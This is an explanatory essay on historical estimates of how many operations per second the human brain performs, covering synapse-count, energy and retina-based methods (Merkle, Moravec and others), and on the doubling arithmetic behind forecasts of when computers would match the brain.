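# When computers would match the human brain: estimates of brain computation and the forecasts for 2015 to 2020

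## Neurons, operations and the arithmetic of a hardware forecast

From the late 1980s to about 2000, several writers tried to predict when computers would match the human brain. Two of the best known were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They estimated how many operations (elementary steps of calculation) the brain performs per second, took the speed of the computers of the day, and assumed that this speed would keep doubling until it reached the brain's. Most of the resulting dates fell between 2015 and the 2020s. Much of that period has passed, so anyone can now check the forecasts against real machines.

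The forecast is a one-line calculation, but its inputs are uncertain. Published estimates of the brain's computing speed range from about 10^12 (a million million) operations a second to 10^25 and beyond. Writers also disagreed about how fast computers were improving, and few of them specified what a computer would have to do to count as a match.

### What there is to count in a brain

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells through branches called dendrites and sends its own signals along a long fibre called the axon. At rest, the inside and outside of the cell differ in voltage by about 70 millivolts. If incoming signals shrink that difference to about 55 millivolts, channels in the cell's membrane open and charged particles rush in, causing a spike, which is a jump in voltage that lasts about a thousandth of a second.

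The spike travels down the axon to its ends, which meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a very narrow gap and slightly raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists summarise the size of this change in one number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the recent activity of the two neurons, and such changes are part of how brains learn. A neuron's firing rate is the average number of spikes it sends per second, in hertz (Hz).

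A forecaster can therefore count the arrivals of spikes at synapses. The number of arrivals per second is the number of synapses times the average firing rate. If each arrival counts as one addition (of the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage), a brain with 10^14 synapses and an average firing rate of 1 Hz performs 10^14 operations a second. All the inputs to this estimate are open to dispute, some much more than others.

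The usual figure for the number of neurons in the human brain is 86 billion, which replaced an older and rounder 100 billion. The mathematician Alain Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found no clear source for the 100 billion and traced the 86 billion to a 2009 study of four male brains. He calculated that a sample of four shows only that the average lies between 73 and 99 billion. A later study applied the same technique to the brains of five elderly women and got an average of about 67 billion. The neuroscientist Roberto Lent (2025), whose group had studied those five brains, defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. He pointed to the difficulty of studying human brains after death, though he too recommended some caution in using the figure.

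Synapses are harder to count, because they show up only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed estimates of their number in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Most of the estimates he found put the average at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, for a total between 10^14 and 10^15. Popular accounts tend to use the bottom of that range. For example, Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) gives roughly 100 trillion (10^14).

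The firing rate is the least certain of the three, and assuming 100 Hz instead of 1 Hz multiplies the estimate of the brain's computation by a hundred. Some neurons can exceed 100 Hz in short bursts, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took 100 Hz as the average for the whole brain. Carlsmith reports that recordings from living brains mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 Hz, and that the experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10 Hz.

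### What there is to count in a computer

A processor runs a program as a series of instructions, each a small command such as "fetch this number from memory" or "add these two". The older measure of computer speed is MIPS, millions of instructions per second, so 100 million MIPS is 10^14 instructions per second. The newer measure, FLOP/s, counts only floating point operations (FLOPs) per second. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the machine stores as a set of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. The two measures do not convert exactly, because many instructions involve no arithmetic and on some chips a single instruction performs many FLOPs.

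Carlsmith points out that the word "operation" has no general meaning. It refers to whatever step the analyst chooses to treat as basic. A brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it delivers spikes to synapses, so someone who counts channel openings and closings will get a much larger number than someone who counts spikes. Both counts can be correct, but each analyst still has to explain how many FLOPs it takes to imitate one of the things counted, and why imitating those things would be enough to match the brain.

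Besides speed, a computer needs enough memory to hold the data and connections fast enough to move it to the right place in time. Bostrom thought it safe to concentrate on speed because memory had grown in step with it throughout the history of computing, at roughly one byte for each operation per second. Carlsmith assumes that memory and connections are sufficient, and warns that his figures therefore don't show which actual computers could do the job.

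The growth in speed is usually called Moore's law, but the name has been used for different rates and quantities. According to Bostrom, Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a microchip was doubling every year, and in 1975 predicted a doubling every two years from then on. Bostrom himself gave the law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months, and added that the latest data suggested twelve. Moore was counting transistors in a given area, while the forecasters wanted speed, but the difference hadn't mattered much up to the 1990s because the two had risen together. Bostrom proposed keeping the name but applying it to computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, which is closer to what forecasters need.

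Moore's law, however it is worded, is an observed trend and is not guaranteed to continue. It had held through the changes from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, which gave Bostrom some confidence in it. He still thought it had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, which for him meant about 2012. After that, he thought, a forecaster would have to look directly at what is physically feasible, which is a poor guide to when it will be achieved.

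### From a gap to a year

If the speed of computers doubles at regular intervals, then after *n* doublings it is 2^*n* times what it was at the start. To find the year in which it reaches a given level, find how many doublings fill the gap and multiply by the time each one takes:

year = starting year + doubling time × log2(required speed / present speed)

The log2 of a number is the power to which 2 must be raised to give that number. Suppose matching the brain takes a computer 1,000 times as fast as the best one available now. Speed must then double about 10 times, since 10 doublings multiply it by 1,024. That would take 10 years at one doubling every 12 months, or 15 years at one every 18 months.

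| Gap between computer and brain | Doublings | Years at 12 months | Years at 18 months | Years at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 10.0 | 14.9 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 19.9 | 19.9 | 29.9 | 39.9 |

Even a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation moves the forecast date by only a few years. If the estimate is ten times too low, computers need another 3.3 doublings to match the brain, whether the original gap was a hundredfold or a millionfold. Bostrom wrote in a note to his own forecast that raising his higher brain estimate tenfold would "merely add three to five years" to the date. The disagreement over whether people have 86 or 67 billion neurons changes the date by about a third of a doubling, or four to six months.

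An error in the doubling time, by contrast, stretches the whole interval, so its effect grows with the size of the gap. Going from 12 months to 18 adds five years to a thousandfold gap and ten years to a millionfold one. A forecaster in 1998 with a large gap to close therefore had more reason to worry about how fast chips would improve over the next twenty years than about a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation.

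The formula reduces the effect of errors in the brain estimate, but large errors still matter. Choosing 100 Hz instead of 1 Hz adds 6.6 doublings, or seven to ten years, which is a lot for a forecast that looks twenty years ahead. Published brain estimates range from 10^12 to 10^25, a spread of 43 doublings, which would take 43 years at the fast pace and 65 at the slower one. The formula can't make a forecast reliable when people disagree over whether a simulation has to include the chemistry inside each cell.

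### What it would mean to match the brain

Disagreements of that size come mostly from people answering different questions. Some want a computer that can do the things a brain can do, such as write a program or review a scientific paper, while others want one that does them the way a brain does, with parts that correspond to neurons. The second kind can require vastly more computation, depending on how much of the biology it has to match.

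Carlsmith compares this to wondering whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge over a river that another bridge already crosses. If the existing bridge is brick, you can count its bricks, and you may learn that 100,000 are enough. You won't learn the minimum, because you have studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building. If the existing bridge is steel, you can't say how many bricks it is "equivalent" to until you specify what you want to know.

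A good brain estimate gives a number of FLOP/s that is enough to do what the brain does, given the right program. The formula uses that estimate to give a date by which the hardware should be adequate. A program that works quite unlike a brain might need far less computation, and so could run on earlier hardware. If the estimate leaves out something the brain relies on, the hardware may not be adequate even by the forecast date. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, thought the estimate might be close to the minimum for some tasks. He expected that the brain does some things with close to the greatest possible efficiency while using most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

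He sorted the meanings of "equivalent to the brain" into four groups. The simplest is the speed needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method. This idea is clear enough but hard to measure, as the bridge shows.

A stricter meaning requires the program to resemble the brain on the inside, but it is hard to say how closely. Carlsmith's example is a simple microprocessor, the MOS 6502, running the video game Donkey Kong. The number of FLOP/s needed to play the game the way the chip does depends on how much of the chip is copied. One engineer might copy every transistor, another only the logic gates they form, and a third might keep the general layout and redesign the rest. All three could claim to have copied the chip, but they would report very different speeds. It's hard to see how people would settle on the right level of detail for a brain if they can't do so for a chip they designed.

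Other meanings cover only programs that somebody could find, by research, by training or by a search process like evolution. For forecasting when AI will arrive, Carlsmith prefers the speed that the first human-built systems to do these tasks will in fact use. That is the right quantity to want, but estimating it requires knowing a good deal about how the research will go. The remaining meanings treat the brain as if it were a computer with a speed rating. The most promising of these is the smallest number of FLOP/s that would cover any task a perfect programmer could get the brain to do, but it is unclear what programming a brain would mean.

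It is not entirely clear which of these Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind, though Carlsmith finds some support for the first, performing the brain's tasks by any method. If they meant that, showing that a machine of the predicted speed can't simulate a brain in biological detail would not refute their forecasts.

A forecaster must also choose which computer to compare with the brain. The world's fastest machine reaches any given speed many years before a machine that an ordinary buyer can afford. In 2020, by Carlsmith's figures, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and had cost around $1 billion, while a V100, a chip common in AI work, ran at about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. Fugaku was thus about 4,000 times faster, a gap of 12 doublings, so the choice between the two machines moves a forecast by 12 to 18 years. A thousandfold error in the brain estimate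 would move it by less. Bostrom stated that his dates referred to the best experimental supercomputers, and he allowed up to another decade before AI researchers would have machines as fast. Other forecasters asked when a $1,000 computer would match the brain's speed.

The two kinds of machine also get faster at different rates. A $1,000 computer gets faster only as computing gets cheaper. The top supercomputer can also get faster because a government spends more, although the extra money saves less time than one might expect. In 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, and the US government had ordered one twice as fast for $94 million. Ten times that budget would have bought at most ten times the speed, which is again 3.3 doublings.

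A brain estimate concerns how fast a finished program would have to run to keep up with a person. Somebody must first write that program or train it, which means running it repeatedly on examples while adjusting it. Carlsmith notes that training takes far more computation than a single use of the trained program. A computer can therefore be fast enough to run the program at a time when nobody has the means to produce it.

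## The first counts of brain operations, 1958 to 1990

### From nerve cells to synapses

The earliest figure that later reviewers cite comes from the mathematician John von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer & the Brain*, a short book that appeared the year after his death. He took it that a typical sense receptor accepts about 14 distinct impressions a second, and he counted each impression as one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no choice. He then treated every nerve cell in the brain as a receptor of one kind or another. For their number he used 10^10, a round figure that also appears in his earlier paper *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*:

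10^10 cells × 14 bits per second = 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second

Von Neumann used this figure to estimate how much a brain might have to remember. He assumed that people never truly forget anything, and multiplied the 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second by the number of seconds in a 60-year life, about 2 × 10^9, to get 2.8 × 10^20 bits of memory. Carlsmith lists the 10^11 figure among estimates of brain computation, but it is the rate at which information comes in and leaves out whatever work the cells do on that information afterwards. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who collected such figures in a 2008 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed von Neumann's estimate under memory only, which fits the original better.

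Alan Turing's 1950 figure was also for storage, so it doesn't belong in a list of speeds. Storage estimates depend on assumptions that have little to do with how fast a brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom also list a storage estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who assumed from experiments that people learn about 2 bits per second while conscious. His estimate was roughly 10^9 bits for a lifetime, about a hundred billion times less than von Neumann's.

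Von Neumann compared the speeds of single components. A neuron needs about 0.015 seconds after a spike before it can respond normally again. The vacuum tubes and transistors of the 1950s recovered in a ten-millionth to a millionth of a second, which by his estimate made them 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. But neurons were much smaller and used far less power. He divided 10 watts for the whole brain among 10^10 cells and got a billionth of a watt each, against perhaps a tenth of a watt for a transistor. He concluded that nerve tissue performs about 10,000 times as many actions per second as electronics of the same volume or power. His numbers also imply a rough upper limit of about 7 × 10^11 spikes per second for the whole brain, since each of its 10^10 cells takes 0.015 seconds to recover.

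He warned that a single figure of merit like his 10,000 can mislead. The brain has many slow parts working at once, while the computers of his day had fewer, faster parts working mostly one after another. An engineer can't always swap one arrangement for the other, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. Any estimate in operations per second has the same problem, since a total doesn't show which operations have to wait for others.

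Von Neumann also doubted that neurons were the right thing to count. He reasoned that if a neuron fires in response to only some combinations of active synapses, a meaningful count should be of synapses. He guessed that this would raise the total by a factor of 10 to 100. Later writers raised it by more because they assumed that each neuron had a thousand or ten thousand synapses.

### Multiplying synapses by spikes

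Synapse counting multiplies three numbers:

operations per second = number of synapses × average firing rate × operations per spike

Sandberg and Bostrom call this kind of multiplication the most common approach. Most early estimates counted each spike as one operation, with little argument.

Ralph Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, gave a very plain version. Merkle was a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and he had dealt with the brain's memory separately the year before, in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*. For the speed he used 10^15 synapses and about 10 spikes a second:

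10^15 synapses × 10 spikes per second × 1 operation per spike = 10^16 synapse operations per second

He proposed the "synapse operation" as a unit because neither MIPS nor megaflops (millions of FLOP/s) seemed quite right for a brain.

Both of Merkle's inputs are at the high end of the ranges Carlsmith later gathered. But his 10 Hz was below an earlier figure from the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who had put the usual average nearer 20 spikes a second when comparing nerve cells with relays and vacuum tubes.

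The nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas got a much lower figure in 1996, chiefly by assuming fewer synapses. As Carlsmith quotes him, he took 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing 10 times a second, and counted each spike as one bit. That comes to 10^14 bits a second. Freitas then noted that large supercomputers handled numbers in words of 64 bits, and divided:

10^14 bits per second ÷ 64 bits per word ≈ 1.6 × 10^12 words per second

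Freitas called this about one teraflop, or 10^12 FLOP/s. The division is hard to justify because it treats 64 spikes, arriving at 64 different synapses, as one arithmetic step. If each spike requires its own addition to the receiving cell's voltage, his inputs imply 10^14 additions a second, and dividing by 64 makes the estimate too low by that factor.

In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), the engineer Carver Mead estimated that the brain performs 10^16 "complex operations" a second. He assumed 10^16 synapses, each receiving about ten spikes a second, which would give about 10^17. Carlsmith noticed the mismatch but did not say which number was wrong.

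Judging from the rest of Mead's paper, the slip is most likely in the synapse count. Mead compared the energy that brains and chips use for each operation. A typical microprocessor then did about 10 million operations a second on 1 watt, which is 10^-7 joules per operation (a joule is one watt for one second). He expected silicon to improve on this by a factor of 100, to 10^-9 joules, before it reached fundamental limits. He wrote that a digital machine would still need 10 megawatts at that point to match one brain. At 10^-9 joules per operation, 10 megawatts is enough for 10^16 operations a second, so that was the total he relied on. To give that total, the synapse count would have to be 10^15, the same as Merkle's.

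### Dividing the brain's power by the cost of a spike

Most of Merkle's article was about a separate estimate based on energy, which uses neither a synapse count nor a firing rate. He worked out how much energy it takes to send a spike one millimetre along an axon, then how many millimetres of spike travel the brain's energy supply can support each second.

Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath called myelin, with a short bare gap about every millimetre. A spike jumps from one gap to the next. The cell's membrane stores electric charge like a capacitor, and each jump discharges and recharges one gap and the insulated stretch beside it.

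1. **Capacitance, the membrane's ability to store charge.** A small gap has a capacitance of about 3 × 10^-13 farads. The insulated stretch is 500 times as long but stores 250 times less charge for its area, so it adds about twice as much again. The total is 9 × 10^-13 farads.
2. **Voltage.** The inside of a resting cell is about 60 millivolts below the outside. Sodium is also more concentrated outside, which has the effect of another 50 millivolts on the sodium ions that rush in. Together these make 0.11 volts.
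3. **Energy per jump.** The energy in a capacitor is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage: ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules.
4. **Jumps per second.** The brain uses about 25 watts. Merkle rounded this down to 10, because a good part of the energy does no useful computing. Dividing 10 watts by 5 × 10^-15 joules gives 2 × 10^15 jumps of a millimetre each second.
5. **Synapses per millimetre.** People can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second. A synapse delays a signal by about a thousandth of a second, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. Merkle supposed that it travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. That makes one synapse per millimetre, and 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second.

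The first four steps use fairly ordinary physics. Merkle chose small gaps and ignored some other uses of energy. Both choices make the brain seem faster than it is, so he regarded 2 × 10^15 jumps as a useful upper bound that was unlikely to be off by more than a factor of ten.

The fifth step is much weaker. Merkle took the most synapses a signal could cross in a tenth of a second, a hundred, and treated it as the actual number. That figure also counts synapses along a single route, but axons branch, and one spike travels down all the branches to all the synapses on them. If 10^11 neurons share 10^15 synapses, each neuron has 10,000, and at one per millimetre it would need ten metres of axon. The synapses are presumably much closer together, in which case the same energy supports more synapse operations than Merkle calculated. But axons without myelin use more energy per millimetre, as he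 pointed out, so it is hard to say whether the final figure is too high or too low.

Merkle's energy estimate was a fifth of his synapse count, and he described it as only slightly smaller. This is about what one would hope to see, since both inputs to the synapse count were on the high side. Mead's energy figures don't provide another check because they depend on the synapse count. He divided the brain's few watts by his 10^16 operations to get 10^-16 joules for each.

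### How far the estimates support one another

Writers went on multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rate long after 1990. Two later estimates, by the computer scientist Alan Dix (2005) and the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), help to show how each input affects the result. Dix's appears in the Future of Humanity Institute report, and Carlsmith quotes Tegmark, who said only that the numbers "might suggest" his estimate.

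| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second at each | Product | Result as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 | 10^16 synapse operations/s |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 (probably meant 10^15) | 10 | 10^17 | 10^16 complex operations/s |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 10^14 | 10^14 bits/s, or about 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Dix, 2005 | 10^14 | 100 | 10^16 | 10^16 synaptic operations/s |
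| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^15 FLOP/s |

Merkle and Freitas assumed the same firing rate, but their synapse counts differed by a factor of 100. Tegmark assumed the same number of synapses as Merkle but a firing rate that differed by a factor of 10. Dix assumed a tenth as many synapses as Merkle and ten times the firing rate, so their totals match exactly by coincidence and do not confirm each other.

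Carlsmith found that estimates of this type, including Bostrom's and Kurzweil's from the late 1990s, range from about 10^12 to 10^17. He attributed the spread mainly to the same two inputs rather than to any real difference in method. Freitas's teraflop estimate is a partial exception, because part of its gap from the others comes from dividing by 64.

Carlsmith also warned that estimates made in the same way tend to be wrong together. All five rows of the table count one step for each spike at a synapse (apart from Freitas's final division). If a computer needed 1,000 operations to reproduce what a synapse and the nearby part of the cell do with a spike, all five estimates would be at least a thousand times too low, assuming their synapse counts and firing rates were right. A sixth estimate of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error. Merkle's energy calculation is more independent, since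 it can rule out a synapse count or firing rate that the brain couldn't power. But it measures how much signalling goes on in the brain, not how much arithmetic a computer would need to replace it.

Merkle's readers soon raised a similar point. In June 1989 Thomas Donaldson told him that the figure might be off by a factor of ten but that this was "trivia", and asked what the estimate was supposed to mean. Merkle quoted the objection and replied to it on an internet newsgroup about nanotechnology.

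Any comparison of a brain with a machine depends on what counts as an operation. In his article, Merkle cited the TF-1, a parallel computer that IBM was building to run at 10^12 FLOP/s, as a sign that hardware would soon outdo the brain. He also predicted that a desktop computer performing 10^25 gate operations a second would one day have the abilities of a billion to a trillion people. A gate operation is a single logical step, such as AND or OR, and an ordinary computer operation takes many of them. Mead estimated that a chip switches about 10,000 transistors for one operation. If a synapse operation counts as one ordinary computer operation, Merkle's desktop would match thousands of times fewer people than he claimed.

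Merkle himself concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations a second. The range extends so far below his synapse count because he also scaled up from the retina's computation, as Hans Moravec had before him, which gave only 10^12 to 10^14.

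## Moravec's estimate from the retina, 1974 to 1998

Hans Moravec based his best-known estimate on the retina, a small part of the nervous system at the back of the eye, rather than on a count of synapses. He worked out how fast a computer must run to do the retina's job, then multiplied by the size of the brain relative to the retina. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. Someone using it must know what the retina as a whole does and have a program that does the same, but doesn't need to know what each synapse does.

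Moravec arrived at the method gradually, and his estimate rose tenfold twice. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), a short history of his forecasts, gives his estimates as 10^12 operations a second in the early 1970s, 10^13 in the mid-1980s and 10^14 in the late 1990s.

### From switching neurons to robot vision

In the early 1970s Moravec was a student at Stanford, writing programs that estimated distance from pairs of camera images. His computer, a PDP-10, performed about a million instructions a second (1 MIPS), which was far too slow to keep up with a moving camera. He reasoned that matching a whole brain must take even more computing power, and tried to work out how much.

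He first wrote up an answer in 1974. Two years later, Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not firing and can change state every thousandth of a second:

40 × 10^9 neurons × 1,000 changes per second = 4 × 10^13 bits per second

Moravec rated the PDP-10 in the same unit. In a millionth of a second it could carry out any of 2^5 instructions, using any of 2^4 registers and any of 2^18 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits, which is 27 million bits a second. Many sequences of instructions give the same result when reordered, and allowing for this reduced the rating to 8.5 million bits a second. The brain's total is 1.5 million times the PDP-10's without this allowance and 5 million times with it, and Moravec called it about a million. A million machines at 1 MIPS perform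 10^12 instructions a second, the figure in his 2004 account.

This calculation assumes that every neuron could switch a thousand times a second, which makes the estimate too high because neuroscientists record far lower average firing rates. It also ignores synapses, an omission that makes the estimate too low. Moravec later stopped counting switching events, arguing that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

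Moravec's 1976 essay also contains an estimate from vision, although his 2004 account dates the retina comparison to the mid-1980s. He supposed that the brain's visual cortex works like the retina but is a thousand layers deep, with each layer applying one simple operation, such as picking out edges, to a million-point image ten times a second. A PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation to one image, so matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He cut this to 100,000 because a program wouldn't need to apply every operation to every part of every image.

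His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, doubted the conclusions and saw a way to test them. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he pointed out that a thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed were the only thing missing, a PDP-10 should be able to interpret a single picture over a long weekend, and the newer KL-10 could do it in nine hours.

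The objection is right that a slow computer running the right program eventually gets the right answer. The best reply is that slow computers make that program hard to find. Moravec (1977), in *Intelligent Machines*, described a program that steered a vehicle by camera and took several minutes to process each image. He often needed tens of images to tell whether a change had improved the program, so each experiment took hours, and he could not reasonably try ideas that would make it ten times slower.

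In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the estimate for his book *Mind Children* (1988), this time from the retina alone. He put the retina's work at 10^9 operations a second and scaled up by the number of neurons to get 10^13 for the brain. Carlsmith's review attributes 10^14 to the same book. The lower figure has better support, since Moravec gives it himself and a published description of *Mind Children* also gives "ten trillion calculations per second". The two figures may be in different units. In 1976 Moravec rated one PDP-10 instruction at 8.5 bits, and at about that rate 10^13 instructions a second would be roughly 10^14 bits a second.

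### The calculation of 1998

The retina is a thin sheet of tissue with about 100 million neurons. Some respond to light, others combine those responses, and about a million, the ganglion cells, send their axons through the optic nerve to the brain. Each of these axons carries a signal about one small patch of the image, mainly whether its brightness differs from that of its surroundings or has just changed. Robot vision programs look for the same two things, edges and motion. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used this similarity as follows:

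1. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point of an image.
2. A million points therefore take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain's volume is 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the retina's, so matching it takes 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

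The figure of 100 instructions had changed little in twenty years. A 1 MIPS PDP-10 that spends 160 seconds on a million points uses 160 instructions for each. Moravec was less consistent about the retina's size. In 1998 he described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, while *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) gave a width of two centimetres and a thickness of a tenth of a millimetre. Taken at face value, these dimensions give the brain about 30,000 to 50,000 times the volume of the retina. His ratio of 100,000 may therefore be two or three times too high, a small error by the standards of brain estimates.

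Dividing 10^14 instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed spikes in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that do the job of a group of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

Moravec checked his estimate against the brain's memory capacity. If each of the brain's 100 trillion (10^14) synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers had long had about one megabyte for each MIPS, so a machine with that much memory would normally run at 100 million MIPS, which matches his estimate. But Moravec explained that this ratio reflects what customers chose to buy, and he knew of machines with far more or far less memory per MIPS. There is no strong reason to expect a brain to follow the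 same ratio. The figure of one byte per synapse was also a guess, and a count of 10^15 synapses would give a result ten times his estimate.

### Neurons or volume

The choice of how to scale up from the retina affects the estimate more than any of these details. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, 1,000 times as many as the retina's 10^8. Scaling by neurons would have given 10^12 operations a second, a hundred times less than scaling by volume. The results differ because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

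The 10^13 in *Mind Children* is a little puzzling in this light. Going from 10^9 to 10^13 takes a ratio of 10,000, which would require 10^12 neurons in the brain, ten times the usual figure of the day. Such numbers did appear in textbooks. Merkle took a range of 10^10 to 10^12 from one of them when he made his own retina estimate in 1989. He supposed that each of the million axons in the optic nerve carries the result of about 100 additions, repeated 100 times a second:

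10^6 axons × 100 additions × 100 times per second = 10^10 additions per second

Merkle's estimate for the retina is ten times Moravec's because he assumed 100 repetitions a second instead of ten. He then multiplied it by 100 to 10,000, depending only on the number of neurons assumed for the brain, and got 10^12 to 10^14 for the whole brain. With the modern figure of 86 billion neurons, Merkle's method gives about 10^13 and Moravec's, scaled the same way, about 10^12.

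Moravec defended the switch to volume in a published exchange, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He argued that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, using the same energy and materials. It should therefore maximize the computation in each cubic millimetre, however many neurons that takes. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

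This is a reasonable argument for scaling by volume rather than by number of neurons, but it doesn't show that all nerve tissue computes at the same rate. Much of the brain's volume is axons that carry signals over long distances, and the retina has little need for those. If these axons do no computing, scaling by volume gives too high a figure. But the larger cells also have many more synapses, so scaling by number of neurons probably gives too low a figure. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two, or outside them if the retina is a poor guide to the brain.

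### Is the retina typical, and is edge detection all it does?

Anders Sandberg raised the first of these doubts in the same exchange. The retina has a highly regular structure that evolution has optimised for one job, and it has to be flat to receive an image. He thought the cortex, a dense three-dimensional network, could have significantly more computing power.

Sandberg also preferred to compare the brain and retina by neuron count rather than volume. By his count, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. This seems to be a slip. Moravec had used a ratio of 100,000, so Sandberg's smaller ratios would mean that Moravec's figure was ten to a hundred times too large.

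Sandberg's own alternative estimate was higher. He grouped the cells of the cortex into about 10^8 columns of roughly 100 neurons and assumed that each column links to about 1 per cent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 spikes a second and one instruction per spike, the total is 10^16 instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. The assumed rate of 100 spikes a second accounts for all of that difference, and it is well above the average rates that Carlsmith later found in recordings.

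Moravec agreed that the retina is atypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for it. He thought 10^14 could be too high or too low. It would be too high if evolution had packed more computation into the retina than into ordinary nerve tissue, because vision matters greatly to survival and the retina has to be thin enough to let light through. It would be too low if the rest of the brain, which doesn't have to be transparent, had evolved better designs. Two years later he called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

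Paul Hughes, another commenter, raised a doubt about the retina itself, asking why the estimate left out microtubules, protein structures inside the neuron that might take part in computation. If they did, he thought, the estimate should be at least a hundred times higher. The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch answered that microtubules exist in the cells of all complex organisms and that he saw no evidence that they compute anything. Moravec replied that he had started from what the retina delivers to the brain, so his estimate should already include every mechanism that contributes, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects".

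The estimate depends heavily on that condition. If the retina signals only edges and motion, 1,000 MIPS is a fair estimate of the computation needed to match it, whatever happens inside its cells. But a program that finds edges and motion does only part of the retina's job if the retina's output also depends on the image in subtler ways. Researchers can test this by recording from ganglion cells while showing images to the retina, then training an artificial neural network to predict the cells' responses. Carlsmith reports that some estimates based on such networks suggest higher figures for the brain than the 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s he found most plausible.

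He gave these estimates very little weight, for good reason, since such a network may use far more computation than the job needs. Moravec noticed a similar effect in 1976, when he wrote that the same vision algorithms would need 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s if he ran them in interpreted Lisp, a convenient but slow programming language. The 100 instructions in Moravec's estimate are for carefully written code. Replacing them with 10,000, whether because the retina does more or because the program is wasteful, would raise the whole-brain figure to 10^16.

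Carlsmith gives retina-based estimates less weight than those based on synapses, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody is sure what it takes to reproduce its functions in full. He finds estimates based on the visual cortex somewhat more useful, as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low. The cortex is more like the rest of the brain than the retina Moravec used, but people know less about what it does.

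### Deep Blue

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Moravec thought the result supported his estimate. Deep Blue had 256 chips designed to do nothing but examine chess positions, and together they examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would need a speed of

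200 million positions per second × 16,000 instructions = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second

to keep up. That is about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov, probably the best player ever, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and this would explain why he and the machine were so evenly matched.

But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got one thirtieth by dividing Deep Blue's speed by his own brain estimate, and then judged the answer plausible. If his estimate had been ten times higher, the efficiency would have been one in 300, which sounds just as plausible for a game that human brains did not evolve to play. Such efficiencies can be far lower. In the same paper, Moravec rated people's ability at general calculation, such as long arithmetic, at less than a millionth of a MIPS, which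 for a brain of 100 million MIPS is an efficiency of less than one in 10^14.

The comparison between Deep Blue and Kasparov could at most have counted against a very low estimate. If Kasparov's entire brain performed 10^12 operations a second, the figure that scaling by neurons gives, Deep Blue would have had three times its computing speed. Even then, the comparison would count against the estimate only if championship chess required as much computation as Deep Blue used. Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions, looking an average of fourteen half-moves ahead, which is not how Kasparov plays. Its method would take 3 million MIPS on an ordinary computer, and a better method might take much less.

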